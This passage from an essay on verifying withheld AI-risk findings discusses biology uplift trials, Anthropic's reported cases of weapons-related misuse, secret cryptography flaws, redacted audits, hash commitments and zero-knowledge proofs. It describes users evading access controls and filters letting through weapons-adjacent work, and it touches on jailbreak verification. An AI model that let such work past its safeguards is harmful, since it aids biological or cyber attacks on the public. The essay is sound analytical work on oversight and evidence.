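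A modest result on proxy tasks is consistent with all three explanations. To choose between them, a reader has to know which steps a real project involves and how hard they are. 1a3orn raises the same issue in asking what stops attackers, and a full answer would be hazardous to publish. The steps are also not independent, because people who can complete one tend to be able to complete others. In Hong and colleagues' model, the increase for completing all three core tasks together was 1.32-fold, slightly less than the 1.4-fold increase for a typical single task and far below the roughly 2.7-fold increase that multiplying three such increases would give.

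According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, a good proxy task must be safe even when a beginner does it wrong. It should also resemble something a plausible attacker would do and be so hard that almost nobody can do it without AI, since an easier task leaves no room for AI to make a difference. They found their own task too easy. The Active Site tasks were so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished, which also hides a difference. Recording partial progress helps. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the chatbot group than in the other group completed the step.

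Romero-Severson and colleagues think that such studies should not chase statistical significance, because people vary too much and the samples will always be small. They would rather watch closely how people use the AI. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment did not have. We learn more about how a chatbot fails in a laboratory from such an observation than from a p-value. But an outside critic has to persuade an unwilling developer, who can dismiss ten people and some anecdotes much more easily than a large preregistered trial.

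The choice of participants raises the same doubt as the choice of task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Most of the experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about skilled attackers than about beginners. Even a careful trial of novices provides little evidence about how much AI would help a disgruntled virologist.

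Developers also lack some of the relevant information. Transformer quotes Anthropic as admitting in early 2026 that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on access to information. If a company with its own biosecurity team cannot reliably translate a test score into a level of danger, a campaign group is unlikely to be able to do so alone.

### Anthropic's five cases

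Evidence of what people actually do with a chatbot would avoid the problem of proxies. The five cases of possible weapons-related research that Anthropic reported in September 2026 are evidence of this kind. Three concerned viruses and two venoms and toxins, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a virus more harmful. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with some of the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. A much stronger model drafted a complete grant application for a third project in about an hour. The filters let through most or all of the work on that project and in both toxin cases.

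Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries, specific biological agents and techniques, although its descriptions mention some viruses. It said it protected identities because the people were working scientists, and naming them or their laboratories could have put them in danger. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. This reason for withholding names is not an information hazard in the usual sense. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that the company held back partly because it was unsure of the scientists' aims.

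That caution was fair to the scientists, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to test. Anthropic does not offer its services in the places where these people worked, so they hid their location to get access. Weapons researchers would do that, but so would vaccine researchers who wanted a better chatbot, so the hiding is almost no evidence either way. One scientist told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious, though scientists also hide unpublished work from rivals. An independent biologist who knew the laboratory and had read the messages might be able to tell which explanation was right.

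The parts of the same publication about hacking and fraud are easier to check because Anthropic lists some of the internet addresses and domain names the culprits used, and other investigators can search their own records for them. For one espionage campaign, Anthropic also cites a report Microsoft published in July on the same method of attack. In biology, the corresponding evidence would be the name of a laboratory and the text of the conversations.

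Anthropic interprets the cases cautiously, as evidence of dual-use research by states of concern that get around its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats" from Claude. It also reports that a 30-day search of activity linked to such states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Readers can therefore tell that the five cases are a selection, but not whether another biologist would have picked the same five or found any of them alarming.

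Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases, because it uses them to argue for checking users' identities, keeping records of their conversations and offering its strongest biology tools only to trusted customers. But it also included unflattering facts, such as an operator who returned within days of being banned, which makes the account somewhat more believable. In the first case, it shared its findings with other AI developers and government authorities, who could act as the independent panel in the invented example if they published their own assessment. Without one, a reader's opinion of the five cases will mostly depend on their opinion of Anthropic.

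## Ways to show that a withheld finding is real

Three months after reporting the five biology cases, Anthropic made a far bigger claim and again withheld the evidence, but this time two governments vouched for the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were not an immediate threat to the public.

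A critic could support a claim without publishing the evidence by relying on official confirmation or on an assessor who has worked inside the developer. The critic could also use a hash commitment, a published digital fingerprint that later proves a secret text existed in the same form when the fingerprint was published. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

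### Confirmation by governments

On December 2, before the AI companies spoke publicly, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that the companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported. The three bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid", according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

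Whitehouse works for neither company, so his statement is some evidence that the finding is real. But he said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who had made it should go to the NSA. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the work. If they had not, the British confirmation mostly repeated the American one. In the invented example with the expert panel, a second independent panel would multiply the odds of a real danger by 6 again, but a panel that only repeated the first one's opinion would leave the odds unchanged.

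People's actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, noticed on the day of the announcement that the NSA had accepted a widely available stopgap it had always recommended against. Organisations seldom disrupt their own plans to support a bluff. These organisations may still be overreacting, though, and the two companies benefit from looking both powerful and responsible.

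In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) also compared the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for with those it would tolerate for now, and inferred which family was probably affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier later said that a reliable source had told him something similar. No official has confirmed either account. Some leakage was hard to avoid, because people cannot replace an algorithm unless somebody tells them which one. Critics of AI developers have the same difficulty. If a critic with a secret biology finding calls for a stockpile of one vaccine, others can guess what the finding was about.

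*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes what happened to everyone who had not been briefed. Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security, understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they talked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, posted one short statement that named no algorithms. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume the worst about the two main kinds of encryption on the web, while a former NSA official said everyone was reading too much into the warnings.

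Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared as investors guessed at the meaning. One US official felt obliged to say that people did not need to hoard food. The joint statement was partly meant to calm this reaction. It also confirmed what the Financial Times had reported two days earlier, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

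Soghoian worried that panic would make organisations rush an upgrade, which could knock out important systems. He also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Only people with access to classified material can answer that. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it is a knowledgeable witness with its own interests.

The confirmations give the public good reason to believe that a real weakness exists, but much less information about how bad it is. "Valid" could describe an attack that would cost a government billions of dollars to carry out or one that a criminal gang will be able to afford next year, although Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

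A small critic has no classified channel and cannot expect a spy agency to vouch for it. But the specialists who read its evidence in private could sign a public statement, and the critic can learn from what was missing in December. The specialists should say whether the finding is real and how serious it is, for example by estimating how much longer the same task would take with a search engine. They should also state what they were not allowed to see, who paid them and whether any of them disagreed. If a gatekeeper such as IBBIS holds the evidence, other specialists could later apply to check the verdict.

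### What an open result looked like the same week

On November 30, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. An internal version of Claude had found the results. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, one of the main kinds of encryption used today.

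Once the papers were out, cryptographers could calculate that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Anyone who disagreed could use the papers to show where the panel had gone wrong, which nobody outside can do for the secret findings. Valsorda found the result reassuring because it suggested that the companies had been attacking the new standards and this was the best they could manage.

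The comparison makes openness look slightly better than it should. Anthropic could publish the lattice attack because it threatened nothing that people rely on, just as critics of chatbots can publish their mildest transcripts. Publishing one finding while hiding another also caused confusion. NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian reads that statement as referring to the published papers, which means it gave worried readers no information about the secret weaknesses, though many could easily have thought it covered both.

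### An assessor inside the company

A developer can also let an outsider examine its internal evidence and publish a report. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster.

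This is better than a company's own assurance because people who do not work for Anthropic examined the data and put their names to the conclusion. METR also contradicted Anthropic in a separate review that month, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. That makes METR easier to believe when it agrees with Anthropic.

Readers still cannot check how METR got from the evidence to the estimate, or tell how far the redactions served the public. Redacting useful research might make the world safer by slowing a race between developers, but it also helps the developer commercially by keeping that research from competitors.

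Redactions can mislead even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose an assessor finds ten pieces of evidence about a model, six suggesting danger and four suggesting safety, and the developer removes five of the six worrying ones because they contain hazardous detail. Each cut may be justified, but readers then see four reassuring pieces of evidence and only one worrying one. The assessor would correct most of the damage by adding one sentence saying that the missing evidence made them more worried.

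The assessor should secure the right to write that sentence before starting work, since a developer that dislikes the findings has little reason to grant it afterwards. A contract could list the kinds of detail the developer may remove and bar it from removing the assessor's conclusions. The report could mark each cut and give the reason for it. For material too dangerous to print, the contract could let the assessor show the full version to a regulator or a second assessor, who would then say publicly whether the redacted report was a fair summary. These terms would do little harm to a developer that wants to hide only hazardous detail. The developer would still choose who gets access, however, and an assessor who hopes to be invited back may soften their criticism.

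Developers are unlikely to offer this access to a campaign group that wants their product off the market. But a critic might persuade an assessor who already has it to look into a specific question. With access to the developer's records, the assessor could confirm that the chatbot gave the answer in the critic's transcript, count how many other users got something similar, and find out when staff first knew. The critic could then publish the confirmation without the transcript. A critic could also open its own files to an assessor the developer respects.

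### A fingerprint of a secret file

A hash commitment doesn't require anyone's cooperation. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the string for "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 string or to make two different files with the same string.

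Suppose a critic discovers on March 1 that a chatbot gives dangerous help with hacking. The critic writes up the finding, runs the file through SHA-256 and pays for a small newspaper advertisement containing the resulting 64-character hash. The developer fixes the problem in June. In July the critic publishes the file, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the advertisement. If they match, the critic had exactly that text in March, and the developer can no longer suggest that the critic wrote it after hearing about the repair. If the critic also emailed the developer on March 1, everyone can see how long the repair took.

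Before computing the fingerprint, the critic has to add a random number to the end of the file and keep it secret until publication. Otherwise, a reader may be able to work out what a short file says. If the file contains only one sentence, which names one of five popular chatbots and one of 200 known kinds of danger, there are just 1,000 possible sentences. A reader who guesses the wording can compute all 1,000 fingerprints in well under a second and see which one matches the advertisement. A random number 128 bits long prevents this because it has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to get through them for a single sentence. The random number matters less for a long report, which nobody could guess word for word, but it is easy to add.

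A match proves that the critic had the text by a certain date. It does not prove that the text is true, because a false report has a fingerprint too. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) includes a valid fingerprint of a fake design for a quantum computation, which no quantum computer could carry out. A critic could also invent a transcript, since the fingerprint cannot show that a chatbot wrote the answers. The developer could make that checkable by digitally signing everything its chatbot produces.

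A critic can also cheat by publishing too many fingerprints. Someone could write fifty contradictory accusations in separate files, publish the fingerprint of each, and later open only the file that turned out to be right. A critic who wants to be believed should therefore announce how many files there are and what sort of claim each contains, and eventually account for all of them.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not include a fingerprint in their joint statement. If they had, cryptographers could eventually have confirmed that the companies already had the findings they revealed on December 5. The fingerprint would not have shown when the companies first found the weaknesses, because it only establishes the latest possible date of discovery.

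Hash commitments work well for hacking findings, since the critic can expect to release the file after a fix or a deadline. A biology finding may have to stay secret permanently, and a fingerprint of a file nobody will ever read is weak evidence. The critic can strengthen that evidence by fingerprinting each transcript separately, with its own random number, and having independent experts check a random sample. For example, a critic who claims that 40 transcripts all contain dangerous help publishes 40 fingerprints. A public lottery then picks five transcripts for the experts to read in private. The fingerprints stop the critic from swapping in better transcripts after the draw.

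If half of the 40 transcripts were harmless padding, the chance that all five picks would be dangerous is about 2.4%, so the experts would almost certainly detect the exaggeration. If only ten were padding, it would go undetected about 22% of the time. The method catches gross exaggeration better than mild exaggeration, and reading more transcripts improves it. It also addresses part of the problem with Anthropic's five cases, where the company chose what to report. The critic still chooses the 40 transcripts, but can't pick the best five for the experts. Everything except the experts' time is free, and a three-person campaign group could set it up in an afternoon.

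### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof is meant to show that the claim itself is true. For example, you might want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour without telling him which is which. The balls look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If you could see no difference, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

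Researchers proposed zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. In modern versions, a computer produces a file that anyone can check, so the prover and the checker don't need to exchange messages. In March 2026, researchers at Google and their collaborators used one to support a warning about quantum computers. Their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that breaking elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much web traffic, would take fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). That is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. A fast enough machine could find a key in about nine minutes.

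Google's team had published earlier attack designs in full. This time it withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of operations, because a blueprint might help an attacker and the world needs years to replace its cryptography. But it thought that keeping the estimate secret would be dangerous too, since people who believe they have plenty of time will wait. Publishing the estimate without evidence was also risky, because cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence and even a mistaken warning could do damage. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company consulted the US government about how to share the result.

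Google wrote a public program that takes the secret circuit as its input. The program checks whether the circuit correctly performs point addition, the step in the attack that uses the most resources, and counts the resources the circuit needs. Special software then produces a proof that the program ran and gave the stated result. Trail of Bits, a security company, explains this with a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs the total. If the total is 5, the proof shows that the secret numbers add up to 5, but not whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

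The program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs. It generated them from the circuit itself, so any change to the circuit would also change the test, and Google could not choose easy inputs. Google also published the circuit's SHA-256 fingerprint, which ties the proof to one design. A circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in a trillion trillion trillion of passing. A circuit with rarer errors could pass, but the attack works even if the circuit fails occasionally.

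The proof covers only the one step. The nine-minute figure also depends on an argument about how often the attack repeats that step, and on assumptions about how fast and reliable future machines will be. Babbush and colleagues state these openly, so other specialists can dispute them. The proof also doesn't show when anyone will build a machine that can run the attack. The attack needs about 1,200 logical qubits, which are reliable units made by combining many physical ones. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, gives the record in July 2026 as just under 100.

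### How Google's proof went wrong

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged a proof of an impossible circuit, and Google's own checking software accepted it. According to the proof, the circuit beat Google's on every measure and used no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations. Google's designs needed at least 2.1 million of them for the same step.

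Ryan had found bugs in Google's program, not anything new about quantum computing. One bug let him feed in operations that the program carried out but did not count. Another let the circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum computer cannot. The cryptography worked as intended and correctly proved that the program had approved the circuit, but the program was faulty. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in software and the people who write it rather than in the judgment of scientific experts. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the program with good instructions, so a critic who uses this method should publish the checking program and invite people to attack it.

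Hiding the circuit also worked badly. Bischoff writes that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, has since described three ways the proof itself caused trouble. Announcing a solution and refusing to share it drew far more attention to the problem than ordinary publication would have. Rivals also learned from the announcement that a solution existed, which can be the hardest part of finding one. Gidney compares this to George Dantzig, who as a student solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. The proof also made it clear to everyone whom to threaten for the details. Google had removed the data hazard but left an idea hazard and an attention hazard.

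Researchers disagree about whether Google should have used this method. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson put "publish" in quotation marks when describing what Google had done, and Babbush and colleagues note that he has wavered between total secrecy and full openness. Trail of Bits thinks such a proof can show how urgent a repair is but cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders and other scientists need the details to do their work.

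### What a computer can check

Zero-knowledge proofs work for claims that a program can test, including many hacking findings. A critic who has found a way to break into some software could write a program that runs the software on a secret input and checks whether it reveals a planted password. Babbush and colleagues cite earlier work that demonstrated this kind of proof on flaws that were already public. The finder can publish a flaw once it is fixed, so such a proof would be most useful during an embargo, when a company denies that the flaw exists and the finder cannot yet show it.

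Some mathematical attacks are harder to confirm. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that a complete attack is very easy to confirm, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster may be too slow to run, so the evidence has to be a mathematical proof. A computer can check the proof, but a human expert still has to make sure that the theorem means what people think it does.

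A zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals the claim. This is a problem for findings like those of December 2026, because the claim would have had to name the algorithm, which Anthropic and OpenAI were not willing to do. A public challenge, in which outsiders create a key and the companies break it, has the same problem.

Jailbreaks are even harder to prove this way, because the program would have to run the whole chatbot on the secret input and then decide whether the answer was dangerous. Proving even a modest calculation takes a lot of computation, and a large AI model performs an enormous number of steps. An outside critic also has no copy of a closed model to run. Proving the model's run might be feasible for a small open-weight model, but the judging program would remain a weak point. A critic could search for a harmless answer that it wrongly classifies as dangerous, much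 as Ryan found an impossible circuit that Google's program accepted as a good one.

The method is almost useless for biological uplift. No program can tell whether a set of laboratory instructions works, or whether a novice would have managed without them. Someone has to try the procedure or test people, as Active Site did. A proof could show that a critic had calculated an average correctly from a secret table of scores, but scores are safe to publish anyway, and the proof would not show that the people in the table existed. A critic with a dangerous biology finding can fingerprint the files to fix their date and use a lottery to choose which ones to examine, but a biologist will still have to read them.
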